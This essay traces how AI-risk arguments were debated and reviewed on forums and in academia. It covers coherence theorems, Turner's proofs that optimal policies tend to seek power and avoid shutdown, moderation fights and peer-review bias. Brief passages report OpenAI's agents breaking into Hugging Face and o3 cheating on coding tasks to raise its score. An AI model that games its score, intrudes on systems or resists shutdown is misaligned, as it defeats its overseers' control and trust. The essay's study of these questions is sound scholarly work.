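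In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued that agents are under pressure to become coherent. An agent that keeps losing things it values has a reason to change, even if no theorem guarantees that it will. This argument is more modest and more plausible than the original, but it still assumes that the agent values something it can lose.

Yudkowsky himself replied in 2026 that developers train AI by grading results, so training would weed out a system that went round in circles, along with any preference for histories full of circles. He pointed out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. In his view, agents with arbitrary preferences about each step would have been too disorganised to do it. Another user answered that the theorems help to predict what an AI will do only after something has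 made it care about outcomes. This user agreed that training could make an AI care about outcomes and thought that future AIs probably would care mostly about them, but said that Yudkowsky had tended to assume this without arguing for it.

The same user imagined a pretend stock market for teenagers who do not care about the fake money and only want prices to show funny numbers such as 69 and 666. Anyone could easily profit from them, and they would not mind. A critic replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who traded coherently. The reply is true of markets, but it applies to AI only if developers or competitors eliminate systems that do not pursue results. That is likely enough, since companies pay for results, but it is a prediction about companies and training methods.

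Shah has moved toward Yudkowsky's view. He originally doubted that large-scale reinforcement learning would produce general AI, but later thought this more likely. That made him expect powerful systems to be more goal-directed, though he was not certain.

Shah's objection appeared eleven years after Omohundro's paper. A year later, Shah wrote that he did not think the community believed it yet. Some defenders have since accommodated the objection by basing their case on training, but others were still calling the title of his post false in 2026.

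### Thornley's objection: incomplete preferences

Shah had accepted that agents must maximise expected utility or risk losing out, but argued that this tells us little. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, looked up the theorems that people had cited for the claim about expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), he denied that any theorem establishes it.

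Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention exploitation, nor do two similar results, Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone can lose money for certain by accepting a set of bets, but they restrict the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro had tried to derive expected utility from the need to avoid losses, but Thornley found that Omohundro had overlooked completeness.

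Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. An agent can have such a gap even though it has to do something when offered the two options. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, where someone may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of cash would make them prefer that pile. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar.

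Such a person could lose money over two trades. They might start with the egg and the dollar, exchange both for the album, and then exchange the album for the egg alone. They have no preference between the options in either trade, but they end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this by following a rule Thornley suggested: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley argued that this rule protects an agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, and never makes it act against its preferences. He assumed that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can plan ahead.

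A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four conditions. His argument for completeness assumes that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, and Thornley's rule breaks this assumption because the agent has to remember what it turned down. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness.

An early, hostile commenter objected to the title, saying that the theorems obviously exist and concern coherence. By Thornley's standard, the commenter argued, nobody could speak of impossibility theorems about voting either, since those also depend on assumptions. Thornley answered that he was using earlier writers' definition, on which a coherence theorem must imply that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will, in at least one situation, pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards.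 None of the cited results implies this. The commenter made a better point by asking for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley said he was working on it, and a year later he proposed a system with no preference between being switched off sooner or later, which would therefore have no reason to spend resources on preventing shutdown.

A more serious reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to close them. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued along these lines in 2023. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent judges everything by two measures that it cannot trade off, and it holds an item that scores 5 on both. It will soon be offered either an item that scores 9 and 4 or one that scores 4 and 9, with equal probability. Each is better on one measure and worse on the other, so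 the agent may well refuse whichever it gets. But if it commits in advance to accepting either, it will average 6.5 on both measures. Once committed, it behaves like an agent that adds the two scores.

Thornley's rule does not prevent this loss, because the agent does not know which offer is coming. He had said that a loss due to ignorance need not show anything wrong with an agent's preferences. That is a fair philosophical point, but no real agent knows what it will be offered, so pressure to close gaps in preferences would be common. His correction is therefore right about the theorems, but it remains plausible that capable AIs of some designs will come to look like maximisers. Nobody published the correction for about fifteen years, and the forum has no agreed replacement for the old argument. The AI Alignment Forum's reference page on the subject, *Coherence Arguments*, is unfinished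 and lists posts from both sides.

### A theorem about power

Omohundro is also an early source of the second argument. In 2008 he suggested that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain resources and stay switched on, since both help achieve nearly any goal. Bostrom later called this the "instrumental convergence" thesis. Omohundro's example was a chess program. A commenter under Shah's post objected that chess programs had become superhuman without ever trying to shut down other software to free up computing power. Another commenter described how a chess program might learn to do so by accident. If it used up enough memory, the operating system might close other programs to make room. The chess program would then search further and win more often, so training would reinforce its heavy memory use, even though it would have no information about the other programs.

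Several well-known AI researchers argued publicly about the thesis in 2019. The sceptics thought its supporters were imagining machines with human instincts. That December, Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, posted the first version of a paper meant to replace intuition with proof. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model of decisions called a Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of a fixed number of states and can see which one. Each action takes it to another state, possibly at random. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with a reward *t* steps away counting for γ^*t* of its value. When γ is close to 1, future rewards count heavily.

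They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\* is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent cannot influence. E is the average over many reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps power on the same scale as a single reward. A state therefore has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

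Turner's informal account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, includes a small game. The agent can take some candy, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Whichever it picks lasts for ever. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, taking the candy leaves one possible future, with an average reward of ½. Waiting leaves two, and the better of two random numbers averages ⅔, so waiting gives the agent more power.

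Suppose that the agent cares mostly about the distant future and that the three lasting rewards are 5, 3 and 1, in some order. Candy gets the 5 in two of the six possible assignments, and in the other four the agent does better by waiting. The same is true of any three different numbers. The theorem is based on this symmetry, and the argument about shutdown follows from it. If being switched off is one of 1,000 possible final states, it is the best one in only a thousandth of the assignments, so most goals favour staying on.

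### What forum readers found

Turner's original post claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. According to *2019 review rewrite*, Shah and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that he had misinterpreted one of his own results. Turner quickly amended the post and published an explanation. About a year later he rewrote the post for LessWrong's annual review, adding a counterexample in which the best policy has about a 91% chance of entering a dead end even though the alternative would leave it with more choices. Shah co-authored the published paper, which passed peer review well after forum readers had found the error and Turner had corrected it.

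In 2021 another reader, who had spent more than 40 hours on successive versions, warned that people should not cite the paper as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, even if a major conference accepted it. An early version included a theorem that far-sighted agents will usually acquire resources, but by the seventh version this had become a conjecture. The reader counted about 19 difficult definitions and could not find a simple description of the environments that the main result covers.

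One of the critic's counterexamples was a car on a one-way street with five places where it can stop for ever, the last of which represents being switched off. Staying at the first place keeps every option open. But a far-sighted agent stays there only if that place has the highest reward of the five, so for 80% of reward assignments it drives on and gives up an option. Turner replied that the agent still stops before the last place for 80% of assignments. The example shows that most goals can favour avoiding shutdown without favouring keeping options open.

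When asked which condition the street violates, Turner explained that the final outcomes available after each action must not overlap. He agreed that the paper did not state this general principle and should. He had focused on survival, where the condition holds automatically, partly because of the conference's "limited page space".

Another counterexample was a game of Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost. Being caught leads with certainty to one final state. The critic argued that applying the theorem requires matching this with something the player can reach with certainty by surviving, which the ghost's random movements make impossible. Most goals probably still favour not being caught, but according to the critic, this theorem does not prove it. Turner thought his paper was already more cautious than most and needed no further warnings.

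At least one careful reader had already read too much into the paper. The critic noted that an influential sceptic within effective altruism had taken an earlier version to formalise the whole instrumental convergence thesis. In his reply, Turner indicated that this was Garfinkel and said the two had since discussed the newer results and their limits. The final paper's acknowledgements list 29 readers, including Garfinkel, far more people than usually referee a conference paper.

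### What the referees certified

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021). They claim in the abstract that certain symmetries are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power, and that many environments where an agent can be shut down have these symmetries. By accepting the paper, the conference endorsed it as sound and worthwhile theory. The paper made no prediction about real AI systems for the conference to endorse. In the introduction, Turner and colleagues leave extending the theory to policies that machines learn in practice for future work, and in the conclusion they state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

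The theorem is about the share of reward functions that favour an action, but engineers do not pick reward functions at random. One forum user imagined a game that can last up to a million steps, with a reward for quitting at one particular step. Averaged over the possible choices of that step, the best policy plays for a long time. But a developer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can reward it for stopping there. Goertzel had made a similar objection in 2010 to arguments about randomly chosen minds.

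In the sequel, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) acknowledged that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be close to optimal. They replaced optimality with the weaker condition that someone can redirect the agent by changing its goal. NeurIPS accepted this paper too. By then Turner was uneasy about sharing the result, because he thought common worries about utility maximisers were subtly misguided.

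In May 2023, Alex Turner added a note to his account of the first paper on power-seeking, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that the theorem treats reward as the agent's goal, whereas in training, reward strengthens whatever the system was doing when the reward arrived. The trained system may end up pursuing something else, or nothing in particular, and it cannot learn from rewards for actions it never tries. In March 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that the field was partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas", and worried that some proposals then before policymakers in Washington rested on unsound arguments.

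Turner may have overcorrected. When OpenAI's o3 cheated on its programming tasks, it was pursuing something very close to its score. But this evidence comes from a trained model, and the theorem adds little to it.

The forum critic's warning came about eighteen months after the first version, and Turner's note came almost two years after that. Academic criticism took longer. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) set out five challenges to theorems of this kind nearly five years after the first version.

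Peer review did not stop readers from over-reading the result, and it probably could not have. The proofs applied to the model the paper described, and reinforcement learning researchers routinely study optimal policies, so a referee had little reason to object. A referee might have asked for a less sweeping title. The page limit also made the scope of the result harder to understand.

A referee who specialized in decision theory might have raised the problem with the coherence argument before it reached LessWrong. Omohundro's 2008 paper appeared in the proceedings of an AI conference with the gap still in it, although philosophers already knew that completeness was open to question. The money pump that Thornley examined comes from work that the philosopher Ruth Chang published in 1997.

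## Who was heard and who was shut out

Many experts never joined the forums. Philosophers who knew that the completeness assumption was open to question did not correct the coherence argument for years, partly because few of them read LessWrong. Some critics who did join were later removed or lost their audience, and in one case an author removed a critic of his own work.

### Loosemore's removal from SL4

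By early May 2006, Yudkowsky had posted to SL4 a section of his other chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, on errors in human judgement. It described an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. Most people choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

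Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, disputed the interpretation, and the argument was still going in August. He said that in ordinary conversation people would probably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not an active feminist. Yudkowsky replied that experiments had ruled this out "a dozen ways from Tuesday". Tversky and Kahneman had tried the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of people still made the mistake. Loosemore complained that Yudkowsky had missed his actual claim, that such mistakes might come from mental shortcuts people cannot do without.

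On 25 August Yudkowsky set out to show that Loosemore did not know the field. In one of its standard experiments, people bet on which sequence will turn up when a die with four green faces and two red ones is rolled repeatedly. Many prefer GRGRRR to RGRRR because it contains more greens, but the longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it cannot be the better bet. Loosemore had just tried the problem, chosen the longer sequence and explained that he had looked at the proportions of the two colours. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was the textbook explanation for the mistake, and that anyone who had read the first chapters of a book on the subject would have recognised it.

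His other evidence was weaker. Loosemore had listed researchers he thought would agree with him. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names, found no papers on the psychology of heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore had no idea the field existed. But the list also included Maule and Hodgkinson, whose 2002 article has the words "heuristics, biases" in its title. Loosemore had evidently heard of the field, though he had missed one of its basic ideas.

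Loosemore then offered to settle the matter by accepting the opinion of any outside expert proposed by someone on the list. He also reposted his side of the argument in at least nine parts, under the title *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. Yudkowsky banned him soon afterwards and then told subscribers to stop discussing the subject.

The two men later gave different reasons for the ban. Yudkowsky said that Loosemore had falsely claimed long experience in cognitive science and thorough knowledge of the conjunction fallacy. Loosemore said that Yudkowsky had quoted him out of context to make him look dishonest, and had acted only when it seemed an outside expert might be involved. As late as 25 August, Yudkowsky had written that he would not accuse Loosemore of bluffing.

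Other subscribers disagreed about who was at fault. One thought Yudkowsky was basically right but that the ban was out of proportion. Another remembered Loosemore as undiplomatic but obviously not a troll, and recalled that the list went quiet for months and many people moved to a new one started by Ben Goertzel. Two readers who went through the archive in 2012 thought it obnoxious to ask for an adjudicator in a scientific argument. Yet the argument was partly about what psychologists had already established, and a psychologist could have helped with that. It had also started over Yudkowsky's own draft. Unlike an author dealing with a journal's referee, he could ban his critic, and nobody on SL4 could overrule him.

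### Loosemore on LessWrong in 2012

When Karnofsky published his objections to the Singularity Institute in May 2012, Loosemore commented that they did not go far enough. He was by then teaching mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York State. He briefly repeated his criticism of the Institute's assumptions about how machines would be motivated, but spent most of the comment on the ban and its aftermath. He called the Institute's supporters a "cult-like community" and predicted that their votes would soon make his comment almost invisible.

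By default, LessWrong collapsed any comment that scored below −3, and readers had to click to see it. A user's total downvotes also could not exceed four times their karma, and people with negative karma could not post as often. One critic in the thread needed 413 more points before he could downvote anything. Muehlhauser had told Loosemore on Facebook that April that collapsing a comment was not censorship. He called Loosemore's description of it "misleading to the point of being dishonest" and linked to the message announcing the 2006 ban. Loosemore compared the voters to members of Congress shouting so loudly that nobody can hear a colleague speak. The comparison is too strong, since readers could open the comment with one click, but they first saw a notice that other readers thought little of it.

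The replies suggest that Loosemore's name and manner both counted against him. One reader upvoted the comment, then changed the vote after noticing that it made serious accusations without links. Another found that some of his early comments on the site had been well received, and that somebody seemed to have gone back and downvoted them regardless of content. A third advised him to open an account under a pseudonym and post only the technical criticism, which was sensible because readers were not judging the criticism by itself. Loosemore made things worse by naming one opponent "Idiot of the Week" and saying that he now visited LessWrong to be entertained by its irrationality.

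Several people pointed out that Karnofsky's post was far more damaging and had received many upvotes. Loosemore answered that the Institute wanted Karnofsky's money. A reader replied that there was no reason to think even a tenth of the votes came from the Institute's staff. Years later, a LessWrong administrator shared an article that called some of Kahneman and Tversky's work incompetent and dishonest, and the link scored 143. Readers were therefore willing to consider an attack on the psychologists at the centre of the SL4 dispute when someone other than Loosemore shared it.

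In a later discussion, Yudkowsky warned readers that Loosemore was "a known permanent idiot". A user who had worked in AI for decades objected that he and Loosemore were the only critics of Yudkowsky's plans with long experience of turning English statements into formal rules and running them in AI systems. He said Yudkowsky had refused to talk to either of them. Yudkowsky replied that being a professor at a tiny college was not much evidence of ability. Yudkowsky had benefited from a forum where people did not need credentials, but the same attitude made it easy to dismiss a critic who had some. Loosemore's removal from SL4 did not keep his technical argument out of LessWrong, where Bensinger replied to it at length in 2013.

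### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and had not worked to create it. Expecting this punishment would give people a reason to help, so reading about the idea might expose them to the threat. The name "Roko's basilisk" comes from the mythical animal that kills anyone who looks at it.

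Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for five years. He did not think the argument worked, but Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky worried that readers might become obsessed or that somebody might find a version that did work. According to an account Bensinger wrote in 2015, Roko had meant the scenario as an argument against building such an AI, so Yudkowsky had shut out a criticism of Friendly AI as well as a disturbing idea.

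The ban also stopped people from posting rebuttals where worried readers were most likely to look for them. One rebuttal is that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing anyone, because punishment cannot change what people did in the past. That may not reassure someone who accepts LessWrong's own decision theories, under which an agent may carry out a threat if having that policy benefits it. But under those theories, people should also refuse to give in to blackmail. Yudkowsky also argued that this kind of blackmail would require people today to know far more about the future AI than they do. These are good answers, and readers could have gathered them in an open thread within days.

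People discussed the idea on other websites instead, and it became much better known. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The writer Gwern said that only a few LessWrong users took it very seriously, but the ban made it look as though the site's founder did. LessWrong had no public discussion that outsiders could check that impression against.

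The deletions started a separate argument about moderation. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a user said they had promised seven weeks earlier to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% whenever Yudkowsky censored something. Yudkowsky had just deleted another post, and the user claimed to have carried out the threat 20 minutes later. With about 6.9 billion people alive, that increase would mean 6,900 expected deaths, though there is no sign that the user could have caused it. Readers disliked the post, as its title suggests. In the same discussion, a commenter compared the moderator's rule to a fine for not wearing a seat belt, and asked whether threatening to ban people who post dangerous ideas also counts as blackmail.

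Another critic made the better argument that someone who hides information for the public good asks everyone else to trust their motives and judgement, which nobody can check without seeing what is hidden. The critic did not think Yudkowsky had achieved anything that justified so much trust. Journal editors also reject papers in private, but an author can send a rejected paper to another journal. Roko's defenders and critics could go to other sites too, though most of the people who understood the underlying decision theory were on LessWrong.

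### Joining the Alignment Forum

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum is stricter. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, new members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. The suggested way to earn it is to post a lot of very good writing on alignment to LessWrong.

Publishing on the Alignment Forum is harder than submitting a paper to a conference, which considers submissions from strangers. Criticizing a post is easier, because posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, where any user can comment, and members can promote good comments to the Forum. But an established professor has little reason to spend months building a reputation on LessWrong before publishing on the Forum, and may not want a reputation there. The interpretability researcher Naomi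 Saphra compared academics' suspicion of the alignment community to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal who works on alignment, has written that some established researchers see LessWrong users as very confident people who know very little.

Critics have also complained that few people employed to work on safety at universities and companies took part. Transformer reported that from around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish or post online, an obstacle outside the forum moderators' control. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering and commenting mostly on appearances rather than accuracy. Company staff might therefore have been unable to explain why an argument on the forum was wrong, even when they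 knew from their own work.

Many forum writers in turn avoided academic venues. Krueger listed the reasons people gave him in 2023: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Academics in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability consequently reinvent existing methods. A better excuse is that academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the most advanced models have changed a great deal. These complaints come from *Transformer*, which has close ties to the people it criticises because it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds much of the field.

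### Who answered the surveys

Scott Alexander, who later became one of the community's best-known bloggers, ran LessWrong's first survey in 2009. Of the 166 people who answered, 160 were men and five were women. Their median age was 25, and of the 158 who gave their race, 148 were white. The 2014 survey had 1,503 responses. Of those respondents, 87% were male, about 55% lived in the United States and 8% lived in Britain. Their average age was just under 28. Many were students, and few had doctorates.

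Computing as a whole was also mostly male, though less so. Women earned about 18% of American bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2014 and made up 12% of respondents to that year's LessWrong survey. The surveys covered readers who chose to respond, so they do not show who wrote the most influential posts or comments. Responses passed 3,000 in 2016 and had fallen to 558 by 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. Longterm Wiki also reports that about 31% of respondents to a 2014 survey of effective altruists had come to the movement through LessWrong, so this rather uniform readership had influence well beyond the site.

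It is hard to say how this affected the quality of criticism. A mathematician of any background can find a gap in a proof, and readers of this kind did find the problems in Turner's theorem. They were less likely to notice which questions were missing, such as who would own advanced AI or which groups it would harm first. Hibbard had raised the question of ownership in 2003 but made no progress with it.

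The figures also support the main defence of the forums, that they admitted people whom journals rarely publish. Yudkowsky did not attend high school or university. Many LessWrong users write under pseudonyms, so readers cannot tell whether they have a degree or a job in the field. The user who showed what was wrong with citing Turner's paper as proof spent 40 hours on it without needing a university's permission. Journals do not formally require a degree either, but an unknown author has to learn a discipline's conventions without a supervisor, whereas a student could post a half-finished objection on LessWrong.

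### Critics who stayed outside

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised transhumanists and believers in the singularity on his blog, *Amor Mundi*, in the 2000s, calling them the "Robot Cult". He argued that their talk of superintelligence, endless life and unlimited wealth repeated old religious ideas about an all-knowing and all-powerful God. He also thought it drew attention away from the ordinary politics of who pays for technology, who benefits from it and who bears its risks.

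Some transhumanists argued with him, but his criticism mostly went unrebutted and had no visible effect on the claims about AI risk. The name-calling gave people an easy reason to ignore him. His argument also did not fit the way the forums worked, because it was about the community's language and politics and could be right without making any particular step of Good's or Yudkowsky's reasoning false. A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, but his point about distraction does not depend on the resemblance and deserved a reply.

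In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made similar criticisms in a study of the field's culture, published in *First Monday*, an academic journal about the internet. They looked at forecasting, research, prize competitions, and community-building through forums and careers advice. They argued that these activities had merged several overlapping groups into a single "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. Members then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and brought the community's ideas into wider debates.

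For example, a student who worries about AI might join a university club, read *Superintelligence*, get careers advice from an effective altruist organisation, and then take a safety job while following research on the forums. At each step, the student meets more people who agree. Someone who finds the founding arguments weak will probably drop out early and never review later work. Agreement within the field is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though this does not show that the arguments are wrong, and physicists train their students in much the same way.

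Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction to LessWrong, where they received three comments. The first commenter said the blocks of text were too large and the main point was hard to find. The poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and the last comment was about formatting. Nobody discussed whether the study described the community accurately.

### Whose harms count as safety

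The narrowness extends beyond the forums. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used a language model to class the papers by title and abstract, which identified 2,182 as safety research, meaning work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and 4,226 as ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

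Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge the effect of this choice, so they also checked the wording of the 254 papers that focused on race, however the model had classified them. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that filters for toxic language, which developers install to make models safer, work badly for speakers of African American English. The model read only abstracts, so it may have missed discussions of race elsewhere in a paper.

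All of these papers had passed formal peer review. Referees check whether a paper achieves its aims and rarely ask why a whole field is not working on something else. The conferences also accepted very little work on the dangers that worry forum writers most. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming by models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks.

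Academic literature reviewers can exclude the forums just as thoroughly. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed 383 papers, nearly all from databases of refereed work. The most commonly studied risk was that noisy or unusual data would make a system fail. They argue that defining safety in terms of human extinction may drive away researchers who work on such problems and doubt the more extreme predictions. They left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though they acknowledged that both are central to discussion in some communities. A reader who relied on their survey would learn very little about the arguments that started on SL4.

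### Famous names in peer review

Readers on LessWrong can see who wrote a post before they vote on it. Many journals and conferences also let referees see authors' names, and experiments show that this changes their decisions.

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment at a computer science conference on web search that accepted about 16% of submissions. Each paper went to four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions, so the researchers could compare the two groups' opinions of the same paper. Seeing these details multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company.

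Suppose a reviewer who cannot see the names has a 20% chance of recommending a paper, or odds of 0.25 (the chance of recommending it divided by the chance of not recommending it). If the names are visible, a famous author raises the odds to about 0.41, or a 29% chance, and a top company raises them to 0.525, or 34%. Reviewers who could see names also volunteered for 22% fewer papers and tended to choose those from well-known institutions. The experiment did not find a statistically significant effect of the authors' sex.

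Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) tested a more extreme contrast, using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it for a journal. Some saw only Smith's name on the paper, some saw only Inoua's, and others saw no name.

| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
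|---|---|
| Smith, the Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% |

All the reviewers saw the same paper, so its quality cannot explain the differences. More than 20% of reviewers recommended accepting it under Smith's name, and fewer than 2% did under Inoua's. This was a single paper in one field, and the gap between a laureate and a novice is about as wide as academic status gets. Tomkins and his colleagues found an effect in the same direction across a whole conference.

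Nobody has run an experiment on LessWrong to test whether a commenter's name affects how readers receive an argument, but something similar happened there by accident. In 2012 Loosemore wrote on the site that Yudkowsky had misunderstood Chalmers's argument about zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no consciousness. Readers voted many of Loosemore's comments below the visibility threshold. Chalmers then joined the thread and, according to Loosemore, made the same point. Chalmers's comments stayed visible, and Muehlhauser said that people valued them even when they disagreed. Chalmers may have explained the point better, and he knew what his own argument was. Two commenters are too few to separate the effect of their names from the effect of what they wrote.

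Hiding names removes much of this bias, and many machine learning conferences do it, although a reviewer can often identify the authors from a version posted online. LessWrong once offered a setting that hid authors' names and scores, but readers had to turn it on. Even then, comments were placed according to other people's votes, which can sway later readers.

### The cost of entry and the cost of disagreement

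Forums made it much easier to join the discussion. A newcomer needed no degree, employer or academic training, and could get an answer within hours. The Alignment Forum restored part of the barrier by admitting only trusted members, but its posts stayed open to comments on LessWrong.

Continuing to disagree was harder. Forum critics argue in public, usually under one lasting name, in front of people who remember earlier quarrels and can vote on their posts. Loosemore was still answering for his 2006 quarrel six years later. A journal referee can call a famous author's proof worthless without facing consequences, because the author doesn't know who wrote the report. Anonymity also protects lazy and spiteful referees, but it would have helped anyone who wanted to tell Yudkowsky in 2006 that he was wrong about psychology.

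The main barriers at journals come earlier, in the years of training and the long wait for a decision, and well-known authors have an advantage unless editors hide the names. An author who gets past these barriers is entitled to a decision from someone outside the argument, and can try another journal if rejected. SL4 and early LessWrong offered no such appeal. Karnofsky did not need one, since he had a funder's reputation and his own organisation's website. Critics with neither depended on the goodwill of the people they were criticising.

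## Attempts to organise review on and around the forums

Experts checked MIRI's proofs line by line in 2016 because Open Philanthropy paid them and gave them a form to fill in. Ordinary forum posts got a careful reading only if somebody competent took an interest. From late 2019, LessWrong's team, a few of its users and eventually the founders of a new journal tried to make careful reading more dependable.

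### LessWrong's annual review

*The LessWrong 2018 Review* opened in November 2019, when most of the posts it covered were more than a year old. The organiser thought that votes and comments often rewarded the wrong posts. Controversial posts attract discussion, while rigorous posts may get few comments because they leave readers little to correct. The organiser did not want to make posting harder, and preferred to reward lasting work after a year, when readers would know whether they had used its ideas.

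Users with at least 1,000 karma nominated posts and explained how each had helped them. According to *The Review Phase*, 75 posts got two or more nominations. Readers then had about six weeks to write reviews, which were supposed to cover whether a post was sound, what it had added and how its author could improve it. Authors could revise their posts in response, or opt out.

Users with 1,000 karma then voted. Each had 500 points to spend, and strong votes used disproportionately more points than weak ones. One user spent 465 points to give a single post a score of −30. The team offered $2,000 in prizes for the top few posts and up to $2,000 for the best reviews. It also put the best posts in a printed book, partly to give authors a reason to tidy up their work, since they could not fix it after printing.

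The results appeared in January 2020 in *2018 Review*. Thirty-nine users had written 120 reviews, and most posts had at least one. The average was 1.6 reviews per post, fewer than the two or three a journal usually gets for a paper. The reviewers had also chosen the posts themselves. Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted.

The organisers reported that many authors had updated their posts with new thinking or clearer explanations, but gave no count and did not separate corrections from rewording. In one well-documented case, the following year's review gave Alex Turner a reason to rewrite his post on power-seeking thoroughly, but Shah and Kosoy had found the mistake in it long before.

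Shah's post on coherence arguments came twelfth of the 75 posts, and a piece by Yudkowsky defending MIRI's kind of research came second. Voters could value both without deciding who was right. The original plan was to ask separately whether posts were useful and whether they were sound, but the final vote produced a single score. A user who analysed the results said that one post did very badly because voters objected to its author.

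The ranking was also imprecise. The median post had 17 voters, so two or three people could move it about ten places. For the first half of the voting period, the site listed the posts in a fixed order, and those near the top got 15% to 30% more voters than the rest.

Still, the vote did more than repeat the original scores. The correlation between a post's karma and its result was 0.36, or 0.43 without the post whose author was unpopular, so karma accounts for only 13% to 18% of the variation in results. The relationship seemed to disappear above about 150 karma, which one reader took as weak evidence that very popular posts had attracted votes because they were already popular. A member of the team offered another explanation, that counting every vote at the voter's full strength until June 2018 may have inflated the highest scores.

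The review became an annual event. RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, counted 339 nominated posts, up from 291 the year before.

### Three volunteers imitate referees

In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review Alignment Forum posts as journal referees would. They wanted to know whether researchers in such a divided field could usefully review one another's work, and how many problems they would find if they treated reviewing as part of their job.

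They began with a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what people could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times as much computing power. His five scenarios included a simulation of evolution and a program trained on every game in a large online store. Kokotajlo thought these would very probably produce AI that transforms the world. If so, forecasters should give more than a 50% chance that a trillionfold increase or less would be enough. A report by Ajeya Cotra had given only about 50%.

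In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, Shimi found the scenarios worrying but too thinly described, with much of the necessary detail left in the references. He mainly objected that the post mattered only if a trillionfold increase in compute was coming soon, which Kokotajlo had not argued. Shimi added that none of the three reviewers had studied Cotra's report in detail, although the post depended on it.

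Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect such an increase any time soon. He argued that anyone who becomes more confident that a trillionfold increase is enough should also become more confident that a millionfold increase is. Shimi conceded that he had misread a sentence but did not see why evidence about the larger figure should affect the smaller one.

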